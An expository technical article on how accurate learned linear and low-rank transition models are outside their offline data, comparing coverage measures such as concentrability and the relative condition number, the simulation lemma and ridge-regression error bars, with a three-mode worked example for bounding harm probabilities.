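# How accurate learned linear and low-rank transition models are away from their data

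## Learning a transition model from a fixed dataset

A transition model gives, for every situation a system can be in and every action available there, the probability of each situation that may follow. Researchers fit these models to records of past behaviour, such as hospital charts, driving logs or a plant's operating history, and use them to predict what would happen under a way of acting that nobody has tried. The records support the prediction if that way of acting keeps to situations that appear in them often. For situations with few or no records, the prediction depends on the structure the modeller assumed.

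The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in some state s, such as a patient's vital signs or a robot's sensor readings. A decision-maker takes an action a, and the next state is s' with probability P*(s' | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A run lasts for a horizon of H steps. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. P* is the true transition model, which is unknown, and P̂ is the learned one.

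The learner has a fixed set of transitions (s, a, s') from an earlier decision rule, the behaviour policy π_b, and cannot collect more. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this setting with systems that include patients, students or customers, where accurate simulators are hard to build and trying untested decisions on people can hurt them. They treat the transitions as independent draws, with the pairs (s, a) coming from a data distribution ρ. This standard simplification ignores the dependence between transitions from the same run.

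When there are few states, a transition model can be learned by counting. The estimate P̂(s' | s, a) is the number of times s' followed (s, a), divided by the number of times (s, a) occurs. This is undefined for a pair that never occurs, because both counts are zero. Laplace smoothing makes the estimate defined by adding one imaginary observation of every next state before dividing. With 50 states, each next state then gets probability 1/50 after an unseen pair, but no part of that estimate comes from the data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses this method for learners that keep gathering data, but with a fixed dataset no later observation will correct the estimate.

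### Values and visits

Suppose each transition can earn a reward. The value of a policy π, written V^π, is the expected total reward over the H steps when π makes the decisions. The target policy, whose value we want to know, is generally not the policy that produced the data.

Many papers, including *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021), use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed horizon. Runs never end, but a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so rewards far beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps have little effect. For example, γ = 0.99 corresponds roughly to a horizon of 100 steps.

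The occupancy d_h^π(s, a) of a policy π is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h when π is run in the true system. In the discounted setting, the occupancy d^π averages these probabilities over time, with weight (1 − γ)γ^t on time t. If the reward depends on the state and action, the value of π is the sum over steps of the average reward under d_h^π, so π affects the value only through its occupancies.

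Importance sampling evaluates π without a model by multiplying each recorded run's total reward by the ratio of the run's probability under π to its probability under π_b. The estimate is right on average, but the ratio is a product of H factors, and Jiang and Xie show that the amount of data required can grow exponentially in H. For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the target policy always makes one particular choice. Over 20 steps, about one recorded run in a million agrees with the target policy throughout. Learning a transition model avoids this problem by splitting the runs into single transitions and recombining them, which is possible because different runs pass through the same states.

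### The probability of harm is a value

Mark some states as unsafe. Pay a reward of 1 on the transition that first takes the system into an unsafe state, and 0 on every other transition. The total reward of a run is then 1 if the run reaches an unsafe state within H steps and 0 if it does not. The expectation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so

V^π = probability that π reaches an unsafe state within H steps.

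Every theorem about the error in a value therefore also applies to the error in a harm probability. Many of these theorems assume that the total reward of any run lies between 0 and 1, which is always true of the harm reward.

Because of the words "first takes", a run that stays in unsafe states for five steps must still score 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) ensures this with a special unsafe state that a run can occupy only once before it moves to a terminal state. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) adds a component to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. The enlarged system is still an MDP in both cases.

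Discounting slightly changes what the value means. If harm first occurs at time T, the discounted reward is γ^T, so later harm counts for less. With γ = 0.99, certain harm at time 100 has a value of about 0.37. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves that the discounted value equals the probability of harm in a run that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The probability of harm by a fixed time H is at most the discounted value divided by γ^H, which is about 2.7 times the discounted value when γ = 0.99 and H = 100.

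Theorists call a value estimate "pessimistic" if it is built to err low, which is the cautious direction for ordinary rewards. Harm is a cost, so a cautious estimate of it should err high. Results about pessimistic estimates can still be applied to safety by estimating the complement of harm, the probability of getting through all H steps unharmed.

### Why a verifier cares about the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems come with quantitative guarantees built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One such guarantee is a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

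A proof "relative to the world model" that harm has probability below 1% under P̂ establishes nothing about the real system unless we can also show how P̂ relates to P*. Dalrymple and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on tests alone, because those cases must assume that test conditions resemble the conditions of use. The same objection applies to a world model learned from a fixed dataset. Good average predictions do not answer it, and Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are open to formal analysis, which helps with the proof about P̂ but does not show how P̂ relates to P*.

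### Linear and low-rank transitions

Counting treats every state-action pair as a separate problem. To learn anything about an unseen pair, one has to assume that pairs have something in common. The assumption with the most developed theory is that the transition probabilities factor:

P*(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s') = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s') + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s').

The feature map φ turns each pair (s, a) into a vector of d numbers, and μ does the same for each next state s'. This assumes that the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d. For any function f of the next state, the expected value of f after (s, a) is then φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is the sum of μ(s')f(s') over all s'. If f is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, this expected value is the probability of harm at the next step, so the harm probabilities of all pairs depend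 on the same d unknown numbers. With d = 3, there are only three numbers to estimate, even for a million pairs. Counting is the special case in which each pair has its own coordinate and d equals the number of pairs.

In a linear MDP, the learner knows φ but not μ. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) uses this definition and also takes the reward to be linear in φ. The definition is still in use, for example in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). In a low-rank MDP, the factorisation exists but the learner knows neither factor. In *FLAMBE*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) give the learner a class of candidate feature maps and a class of candidate μ's, and assume that these classes contain the true ones, an assumption known as realizability. The terminology varies, and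 Foster and Rakhlin use "low-rank MDP" even when φ is known.

Knowing φ is a much stronger assumption than it may sound. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that plugging features from an arbitrary deep network into a bound for linear MDPs violates the bound's assumptions and can produce misleading confidence. The bound requires the true transitions to be linear in the features, and this can be false even when the features predict well on the data.

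The factorisation is easiest to picture when φ(s, a) is itself a probability vector. Agarwal and colleagues describe the mechanism. The pair (s, a) determines the probabilities of d hidden modes, chance picks one mode z, and the next state then comes from that mode's own distribution ν(s' | z), with no further regard to s or a. So

P*(s' | s, a) = the sum over modes z of φ_z(s, a)ν(s' | z).

Each mode does not depend directly on the previous one, so the process stays Markov. The modes are hidden because the data contain only s, a and s', and two modes may produce the same next state.

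This picture covers only part of the low-rank family, because the general definition allows negative entries in φ and μ. Those entries can make the representation far smaller. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some MDPs with features of dimension on the order of n² need a number of modes exponential in n. The mode picture is still the one to use for reasoning about coverage, since it lets us count how often the data went through a mode instead of asking how much information they contain about a direction in feature space.

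### The simulation lemma

A model can be wrong by a little at each step, and a policy takes many steps. The simulation lemma says exactly how the errors add up. Fix a policy, a starting distribution and a reward rule, and run the policy under P* and under P̂. Write V*_{h+1}(s') for the expected reward still to come in the true system once transition h has landed in s', counting any reward paid on arrival, and V̂_{h+1}(s') for the same quantity under the learned model. The gap between the true value and the learned value is

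Σ_h E_{(s, a) ~ d_h^π} [ Σ_{s'} (P*(s' | s, a) − P̂(s' | s, a)) V̂_{h+1}(s') ],

and it is equally

Σ_h E_{(s, a) ~ d̂_h^π} [ Σ_{s'} (P*(s' | s, a) − P̂(s' | s, a)) V*_{h+1}(s') ],

where d̂_h^π is the policy's occupancy under P̂. The first expression averages the one-step errors over visits in the true system and weighs them by learned values. The second averages over visits in the learned model and weighs by true values. Both are exact equalities.

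The proof swaps the models one transition at a time. Let W_k be the value of a run whose first k transitions follow P* and whose remaining transitions follow P̂. Then W_0 is the learned value and W_H the true one, so the gap is the sum of W_k − W_{k−1} for k from 1 to H. The runs behind W_k and W_{k−1} behave identically until the policy has chosen its action at step k, and by then both have followed P* throughout, so the pair (s, a) has distribution d_k^π. Transition k follows P* in one run and P̂ in the other. From there on both follow P̂, so landing in s' is worth V̂_{k+1}(s') in either. The difference is the k-th term of the first expression. Starting with P̂ and switching to P* gives the second. Foster and Rakhlin prove the learned-visits form by a similar telescoping sum, and exchanging the two models in their lemma gives the other. Uehara and colleagues state both in discounted form,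 where the sum over steps becomes a factor of γ/(1 − γ) times an average over the discounted occupancy. (Their printed second form mixes value functions from the two models. Both should come from the same one, the model whose visits are not doing the averaging.)

When the values are harm probabilities, they lie between 0 and 1, so each term is at most the total variation distance between P*(· | s, a) and P̂(· | s, a), averaged over visits. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. If the probability of harm within ten steps is 0.4% under P̂, certifying that the true probability is below 1% requires the average one-step errors to add up to less than 0.6 percentage points, or 0.06 percentage points per step. With the same margin over 100 steps, the allowance falls to 0.006 percentage points per step.

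Averaging the one-step error over visits is essential. The original version of the lemma uses the largest one-step error at any pair, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains why that bound becomes loose over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 per step, a total variation error of 0.01 at every pair gives a bound of 99 on the value gap, although no value can exceed 100. The paper tightens the bound by tracking how far the two runs have diverged at each step. A fixed dataset creates a worse problem that tightening the horizon factor cannot remove. The one-step error may be as large as 1 at a pair without data, which makes the worst-case bound uninformative even for a policy that never goes near that pair.

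In the learned-visits form, a verifier can compute d̂_h^π because P̂ is known, and can replace the unknown V* by its upper limit of 1. Although this form weights errors by the visits P̂ predicts, it still covers the case where P̂ wrongly predicts that the policy avoids a dangerous region. A real run can leave the predicted routes only at a pair that lies on one of them, and the error at that pair enters the sum. The true-visits form needs d_h^π, which nobody can compute without P*, but it suits proofs that compare the policy with the data, since ρ also comes from the true system.

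Neither form gives the one-step error. Maximum likelihood picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, which keeps that error small on average over ρ, but the lemma requires it to be small on average over the target policy's visits.

### An example with three modes

In this example, a system has three hidden modes. At each step the dataset holds 1,000 transitions. Of these, 900 come from pairs with φ = (1, 0, 0), which always go through mode 1, and 100 come from pairs with φ = (0, 1, 0), which always go through mode 2. None go through mode 3. A transition ends in harm with probability 1% through mode 1 and 4% through mode 2, so each step's data contain about nine harmful transitions through mode 1 and four through mode 2. For mode 3 the probability is an unknown q. Three other pairs, u, v and w, never occur in the data.

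| Pair | φ | Transitions per step | Harm at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| mode-1 pairs | (1, 0, 0) | 900 | 1% |
| mode-2 pairs | (0, 1, 0) | 100 | 4% |
| u | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5% |
| v | (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0 | 2.3% + 0.05q |
| w | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | q |

These probabilities are for a single step. Over ten steps, a policy that visits only mode-1 pairs has a probability of harm of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

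A count-based learner cannot distinguish u, v and w, because each has zero observations. The factorisation separates them. Behaviour at u is half mode 1 and half mode 2, and the data contain plenty of both. The data also cover 95% of the behaviour at v, but the other 5% could be anything. For w, the data contain nothing relevant. Suppose P̂ has the first two modes exactly right and treats mode 3 as harmless, when that mode's true probability of harm, q, is 40%. For a policy that acts only once, the simulation lemma reduces to the one-step error in the harm probability. That error is zero at u, two percentage points at v (a true 4.3% against a predicted 2.3%) and 40 percentage points at w.

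All this assumes the φ column is known, as it is in the linear case. If the learner also has to find φ, it has to infer the entry for u. A candidate feature map that gives u the vector (0, 0, 1) and agrees with the true map on every recorded pair fits the data as well as the true map does, but under it the harm at u is as unknown as the harm at w.

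## How coverage is measured

A coverage coefficient bounds how much a learned model's average one-step error can grow when the average is taken over the target policy's visit distribution d^π instead of the data distribution ρ. Several definitions are in use, and for the same policy and dataset, one can give 3 and another infinity. The formulas below omit the step index. With a finite horizon, they apply to each step separately, and the largest value is used.

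### Density ratios

Concentrability, written C_∞ here, is the largest ratio d^π(s, a)/ρ(s, a) over all pairs. By convention 0/0 is 0, and a positive number divided by 0 is infinity. For any error g(s, a) that is never negative,

E_{d^π}[g] = Σ ρ(s, a) · [d^π(s, a)/ρ(s, a)] · g(s, a) ≤ C_∞ · E_ρ[g].

C_∞ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If C_∞ is at most 5, an average error of 0.1% on the data means an average error of at most 0.5% on the policy's visits. With finitely many pairs, C_∞ is finite exactly when every pair the policy can reach has some chance of appearing in the data.

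Early theory assumed a bounded ratio for every policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits the coefficient to Munos (2005) and Antos and colleagues (2008), whose results concern algorithms that go through a series of policies to reach a good one. Those policies aren't known in advance, so the theorems assume coverage of every policy.

For some systems, no dataset can keep this ratio small for every policy. Jiang and Xie give an example from Chen and Jiang (2019), in which the states form a tree and each of the |A| actions leads to a different branch. After H steps there are |A|^H possible paths, each ending at a different state-action pair. The probabilities under ρ sum to 1, so at least one of these final pairs has probability 1/|A|^H or less. A policy that follows the path to that pair reaches it with probability 1, so its ratio is at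 least |A|^H, which is more than a million with two actions and 20 steps.

Later results require much less coverage. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) distinguishes full coverage, where the ratio is bounded for all policies, from partial coverage, where it is bounded for one policy of interest. A verifier normally needs only partial coverage, because the policy is already fixed when the audit begins.

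The maximum can be a harsh summary of the ratios. An alternative is their second moment under the data, E_ρ[(d^π/ρ)²], which equals the sum of d^π(s, a)²/ρ(s, a) over all pairs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_{d^π}[g] = E_ρ[(d^π/ρ) · g] ≤ √(E_ρ[(d^π/ρ)²] · E_ρ[g²]).

The second moment is never larger than C_∞, because it is the ratio's average over the policy's visits and C_∞ is the ratio's maximum. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, and visits all other pairs in the same proportions as the data. Then C_∞ is 100, but the second moment is about 1.98. Both are infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that has zero probability under the data distribution.

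### The relative condition number

Density ratios protect against every possible error function g. A linear MDP with known features allows far fewer. Take any function f of the next state, such as the harm still to come. The error in its expected value after (s, a) is x·φ(s, a), where x is the sum of (μ(s') − μ̂(s'))f(s') over all next states and μ̂ is the learned version of μ. The vector x is the same for every pair. It is therefore enough to compare mean squared errors of this one form:

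C_π = sup over x of E_{d^π}[(x·φ)²] / E_ρ[(x·φ)²] = sup over x of xᵀΣ_πx / xᵀΣ_ρx.

The relative condition number compares Σ_π and Σ_ρ, the averages of the matrix φφᵀ over the policy's visits and over the data. (Jiang and Xie use the symbol C_π for the density ratio.) Agarwal and colleagues introduced it to analyse policy-gradient methods. For the numerator, they drew states from the comparison policy's visits but chose actions uniformly at random, whereas papers on fixed datasets use the policy's own actions.

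C_π never exceeds C_∞. Setting g = (x·φ)² in the density-ratio inequality gives E_{d^π}[(x·φ)²] ≤ C_∞ · E_ρ[(x·φ)²] for every x, and dividing both sides by E_ρ[(x·φ)²] gives the bound.

The two coefficients are equal when the features are one-hot, meaning that each pair has its own coordinate, as in counting. Both matrices are then diagonal, with the probabilities d^π(s, a) and ρ(s, a) as entries. The ratio becomes Σx_i²d_i / Σx_i²ρ_i, a weighted average of the density ratios d_i/ρ_i. This average is at most the largest density ratio, and equals it when x points along that pair's coordinate. If any pair has ρ_i = 0 and d_i > 0, both coefficients are infinite.

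With general features, C_π is finite when every feature vector the policy encounters is a linear combination of feature vectors in the data, even if the pairs themselves don't appear there. If a direction x satisfies x·φ = 0 at every recorded pair, it also gives zero at any linear combination of those feature vectors. A feature vector outside their span has a component orthogonal to all of them, and an x along that component makes the denominator zero and the numerator positive, so C_π is infinite.

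A common bound on C_π doesn't depend on the policy. If no feature vector is longer than B, then C_π ≤ B²/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this bound may be pessimistic. For one-hot features, σ_min is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data, so the bound is at least the number of pairs.

The shortcut also depends on the basis chosen for the features. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace φ with Mφ and adjust μ to match without changing any transition probability. This leaves C_π the same but generally changes B²/σ_min.

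### The trace form

Uehara and colleagues define coverage by C_π and add in a footnote that the trace of Σ_πΣ_ρ⁻¹ is an equivalent definition. The two agree only up to a factor of d. Substituting y = Σ_ρ^{1/2}x into the definition shows that C_π is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ^{−1/2}Σ_πΣ_ρ^{−1/2}. The trace is the sum of all d eigenvalues, and none of them is negative. Hence

C_π ≤ trace ≤ d · C_π.

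The trace can be as small as C_π or as large as d times C_π. If the policy's visits match the data exactly, every eigenvalue is 1, so C_π is 1 and the trace is d. If the policy always produces the same feature vector φ, only one eigenvalue is positive, so C_π and the trace both equal φᵀΣ_ρ⁻¹φ. When an error bound grows with the square root of coverage and d = 100, using C_π in a bound proved for the trace can make the bound ten times too small.

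### Ratios over a class of models

Uehara and Sun define a coefficient that needs no features at all, only the class of models from which the learner chooses:

C†_π = sup over P' in the class of E_{d^π}[TV(P', P*)²] / E_ρ[TV(P', P*)²],

where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions at (s, a). A large value means that some candidate looks nearly right on the data and is badly wrong where the policy goes. The density-ratio inequality with g = TV² shows that C†_π ≤ C_∞. If the class contains every possible transition model, the two are equal, because some candidate differs from P* only at the pair with the worst ratio.

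A narrow model class can reduce the coefficient to 1. Suppose the modeller assumes that actions fail with the same unknown probability everywhere, and that everything else about the system is known. Any wrong candidate model is then equally wrong at every state-action pair, so data from a small part of the system cover every policy. This relies entirely on the assumption that the true model is in the class.

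For linear MDPs with known φ, the trace turns out to be an upper bound on C†_π. At any pair, TV is the error in the probability of some event, and every such error has the form x·φ(s, a). By Cauchy–Schwarz,

(x·φ)² ≤ (φᵀΣ_ρ⁻¹φ) · E_ρ[(x·φ)²] ≤ (φᵀΣ_ρ⁻¹φ) · E_ρ[TV²].

Taking the worst event at each pair and then averaging over the policy's visits gives C†_π ≤ trace ≤ d · C_π.

This argument fails when the learner must also find φ, because candidate models then disagree about the features. For example, suppose a candidate map gives the unseen pair u the vector (0, 0, 1). Combined with the true μ, this map has no error on the data but a positive error at u, unless mode 3 behaves like an even mix of modes 1 and 2. If the model class contains this model, C†_π is infinite for the policy that always uses u.

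Uehara and Sun still prove a guarantee for low-rank MDPs in terms of C_π, computed with the unknown true features. Their theorem also assumes a limit on how much less likely the behaviour policy is to take an action than the target policy. The policy that always uses u violates this condition if the recorded runs include u's state but never its action.

### Coverage of the average feature

A value depends on the policy's errors only through their average, and positive and negative errors can cancel. C_π squares the errors before averaging them over the policy's visits and so rules out any cancellation. Averaging first gives the mean-feature form:

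E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ E_{d^π}[φ] = sup over x of (E_{d^π}[x·φ])² / E_ρ[(x·φ)²].

This parameter is never larger than C_π, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. It is also never larger than the second moment of the density ratio, and the two are equal for one-hot features. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls it the tightest known coverage parameter for estimating a policy's value from linear features.

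A small mean-feature coefficient guarantees accuracy only on average. Suppose one action is followed by the next-state distribution p and another by q, and the only action in the data is followed by an even mix of the two. A policy that tosses a coin between the unrecorded actions has the same mean feature as the data, so its mean-feature coefficient is 1, even though its C_π is infinite. If the recorded action causes harm 2% of the time, so will the coin-tossing policy, but one of its two actions might cause harm 4% of the time and the other never. Certifying the coin-tossing policy therefore doesn't certify a policy that always picks the same one of those actions. Jiang and Xie point out that, in general, accurate predictions across a whole distribution of starting points require the squared kind of coverage.

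Amortila and colleagues extend the idea to problems where the target policy's value function is linear in φ but the transitions may not be. They use the data distribution to fit a matrix that predicts the average next feature vector from the current one. They apply this matrix repeatedly to the policy's average initial feature, add up the discounted results, and measure the total with Σ_ρ⁻¹. They call the result feature-dynamics coverage. In a linear MDP, the matrix predicts average features exactly, and the coefficient reduces to the mean-feature form. With one-hot features, it becomes the second moment of the density ratio. In other cases, the predicted features can grow without limit, even though the true average feature is bounded.

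### The best coverage a system allows

All the coefficients so far describe a particular dataset. Coverability, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, is a property of the system alone. It is the smallest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by someone who knew P*:

C_cov = inf over distributions ν of sup over π of max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a)/ν(s, a).

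Xie and colleagues show that C_cov equals the sum of R(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where R(s, a) is the highest probability with which any policy can reach (s, a). If the ratio for some ν is at most C for every policy, then R ≤ C·ν at every pair, and summing gives ΣR ≤ C because ν sums to 1. Choosing ν proportional to R achieves the ratio ΣR. In the tree example, each of the |A|^H final pairs has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so the sum is |A|^H. In general, the sum is at most the number of state-action pairs.

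Low-rank structure allows a much smaller coverage ratio. The probability that a policy lands in state s' is its average feature at the previous step multiplied by μ(s'), so all policies' state distributions lie in a d-dimensional space. Jiang and Xie sketch how to use this. One can choose d policies, called a "barycentric spanner", such that every other policy's state distribution is a linear combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. The probability that any policy is in s' is then at most the sum of the d chosen policies' probabilities, which is d times their average. Data that draw states from this average and choose actions uniformly therefore have a ratio of at most d|A|. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) lists d|A| as the standard bound for linear and low-rank MDPs.

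With three modes and two actions, the bound is 6 regardless of how many states the system has. Xie and colleagues also prove that coverability does not rise if we replace each state with rich observations that identify it, such as camera images, or add background noise that the actions cannot influence.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that some distribution on at most d² pairs keeps the relative condition number C_π at or below d for every policy. One can construct this distribution from the features alone by fitting the smallest ellipsoid around them. In the three-mode system, a dataset split equally between pure examples of each mode achieves this bound, because Σ_ρ is then one third of the identity matrix and C_π is at most 3.

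These results show that a good dataset could exist, but they don't guarantee that the available dataset is good. For example, the three-mode system has low coverability, but its data contain nothing from mode 3.

### The three modes again

In that dataset, 90% of transitions come from mode-1 pairs and 10% from mode-2 pairs, so Σ_ρ is diagonal with entries 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The table gives the coefficients for seven policies, assuming that φ is known and that, within each group of recorded pairs, each policy divides its visits in the same proportions as the data.

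| Policy | C_∞ | Second moment | C_π | Trace | Mean-feature form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same visits as the data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| mode-1 pairs only | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| mode-2 pairs only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| half mode-1 pairs, half mode-2 pairs | 5 | 2.78 | 5 | 5.56 | 2.78 |
| always u | ∞ | ∞ | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| always v | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| always w | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

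For u, whose features are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the relative condition number is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 ≈ 2.78. The density ratio is infinite because u never occurs in the data. By the feature measure, u is better covered than the mode-2 pairs, which do occur. Half of what happens after u goes through the plentiful mode 1, while a policy confined to mode-2 pairs relies entirely on a tenth of the data. (In the first row the trace is 2, not 3, because the data reach only two of the three directions.)

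C_π is infinite for both v and w, although only 5% of v's transitions go through mode 3. In the direction of the missing mode, x = (0, 0, 1), the numerator xᵀΣ_πx is 0.05² = 0.0025 for v and 1 for w, but the denominator is 0 for both. Any positive weight on the missing mode makes C_π infinite.

The supremum is so severe because it ranges over vectors x of any length. No data constrain the third coordinate of x, so the formula puts no limit on the error through mode 3. But an error in a harm probability cannot exceed 1. With that limit, the missing mode can add at most 5 percentage points to the one-step error at v and 100 at w.

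Five percentage points is still far too much for a claim that harm has probability below 1%, so v is no better than w for that purpose. A smaller gap may not matter. If a policy sends 0.01% of its transitions through the missing mode at each of ten steps, that mode can add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the total probability of harm. The 1% claim could still hold, even though C_π is infinite.

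Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy soften the density ratio in a way that captures this. With a fixed data distribution in place of their mixture of exploring policies, their measure is

Ψ_ε = E_{d^π}[d^π / (ρ + ε·d^π)].

It is never larger than 1/ε, and for errors g between 0 and 1 it guarantees

E_{d^π}[g] ≤ 2√(Ψ_ε · E_ρ[g²]) + ε·Ψ_ε.

If a policy makes 0.01% of its visits to unseen pairs and otherwise matches the data, then with ε = 0.0001, Ψ_ε is about 2 and the final term adds only 0.02 percentage points. If a policy always visits unseen pairs, Ψ_ε is 1/ε and the final term is 1, so the bound is uninformative, as it should be. Adding a small constant to Σ_ρ has a similar effect in feature space for error bars built on the data covariance.

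### The measures compared

| Measure | Formula | Needs known features? | Depends on P*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrability, all policies | sup over π of max d^π/ρ | no | yes |
| Concentrability, one policy (C_∞) | max d^π/ρ | no | yes, through d^π |
| Second moment of the ratio | E_ρ[(d^π/ρ)²] | no | yes, through d^π |
| Relative condition number (C_π) | sup xᵀΣ_πx / xᵀΣ_ρx | yes, to compute it | yes, through Σ_π |
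| Trace form | trace of Σ_πΣ_ρ⁻¹ | yes, to compute it | yes, through Σ_π |
| Model-class coefficient (C†_π) | sup E_{d^π}[TV²] / E_ρ[TV²] | no, but needs a model class | yes, through d^π and TV |
| Mean-feature form | E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀΣ_ρ⁻¹E_{d^π}[φ] | yes, to compute it | yes, through d^π |
| Feature-dynamics coverage | mean-feature form with predicted features | yes | only through averages over the data distribution |
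| Eigenvalue bound | B²/σ_min(Σ_ρ) | yes | no |
| Coverability (C_cov) | inf over ν of sup over π of max d^π/ν | no | yes, but not on the data |

For a given policy and dataset, the main inequalities are

mean-feature form ≤ C_π ≤ C_∞ ≤ all-policy concentrability,

with C_π ≤ trace ≤ d·C_π and C†_π ≤ C_∞. The second moment also lies between the mean-feature form and C_∞, but it has no fixed order relative to C_π. It is smaller for the policy that splits its time between mode-1 and mode-2 pairs, and larger for the one that always uses u.

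The smaller coefficients give stronger guarantees, but almost all of them depend on where the policy goes in the true system, and therefore on the unknown P*. The eigenvalue bound avoids this dependence by requiring the data to cover every direction, whether or not the policy uses it. In the three-mode example σ_min is zero, so the bound is infinite even for the behaviour policy that produced the data.

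## Error bars and pessimistic planning when the features are known

When φ is known, a verifier can bound a policy's value without knowing which states the policy visits in the true system. It uses the recorded transitions to compute an error bar for the prediction at each state-action pair, including pairs that do not occur in the data. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, combining these error bars into a bound on the policy's value.

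### An error bar for every pair

Fix a step and a function V of the next state, with values between 0 and B. For example, V could be 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, with B = 1. In a linear MDP, the expected value of V after (s, a) is φ(s, a)·θ, where the unknown vector θ is the same for every pair. Each of the K recorded transitions at this step therefore gives a noisy observation of θ:

V(s'_i) = φ_i·θ + ε_i.

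Here φ_i is the feature vector of the i-th recorded pair, and the noise ε_i averages zero given that pair.

Ridge regression picks the vector θ̂ that minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ‖θ̂‖². The extra term, with a small λ such as 1, gives the problem a unique solution even if the data miss a direction. That solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i V(s'_i), where Λ = Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ + λI.

The matrix Λ is roughly K times Σ_ρ, plus λ in every direction. Substituting the formula for V(s'_i) gives the error at any pair:

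φ·θ̂ − φ·θ = φᵀΛ⁻¹n − λφᵀΛ⁻¹θ, where n = Σ_i φ_iε_i.

The vector n is the accumulated noise, and the term with θ is the bias from shrinking the estimate towards zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |φᵀΛ⁻¹x| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)·√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) for any vector x. Applying it to both terms yields

|φ·θ̂ − φ·θ| ≤ β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), for any β ≥ √(nᵀΛ⁻¹n) + √λ‖θ‖.

Only √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) varies from pair to pair. n and θ are the same for every pair, so one high-probability bound on nᵀΛ⁻¹n gives valid error bars for all pairs at once, even if there are infinitely many.

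Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, supply that bound. For a fixed V, with probability at least 1 − δ,

nᵀΛ⁻¹n ≤ B²(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + K/λ)).

The data collectors may have chosen each action based on earlier runs. The recorded next states only need to follow the true transition probabilities. This assumption is weaker than the usual one of independent draws from ρ, and it suffices because Λ contains the pairs that were actually recorded.

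With one-hot features, the root at a state-action pair with N observations is 1/√(N + λ), so the error bar shrinks as observations accumulate. For general features, Jin and colleagues offer a Bayesian interpretation. If λ = 1, the coordinates of θ have independent standard normal priors, and the noise has variance 1, then φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is the variance that remains in the prediction at (s, a) after observing the data.

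### When V comes from the same data

Over several steps, the regression at step h replaces the fixed function V with V̂_{h+1}, an estimate of the reward still to come. The learner computes V̂_{h+1} from the later steps of the same trajectories. Those steps start from the next states s'_i that the step-h regression uses as its outcomes, so the noise may not average to zero.

For example, suppose the learner lowers V̂_{h+1} at states with few records, as the algorithm below does. A next state that happened to come up unusually often then has both a higher V̂_{h+1} and more weight in the average over recorded next states, so that average will tend to be too high.

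The remedy is to bound the noise for every function that V̂_{h+1} could be. In the algorithm below, a vector of d regression coefficients, a d × d matrix in the penalty and the number β determine each function. Jin and colleagues choose a finite list of functions such that every possible V̂_{h+1} lies within dH/K of one on the list. They then apply the fixed-V bound to each function on the list, dividing the allowed failure probability among them (a union bound).

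The logarithm of the list's length grows like d², up to logarithmic factors, because the matrix has d² entries. This logarithm takes the place of log(1/δ) in the noise bound, so β grows like d instead of √d. With λ = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and a total failure probability of ξ, the result is

β = c·dH·√log(2dHK/ξ).

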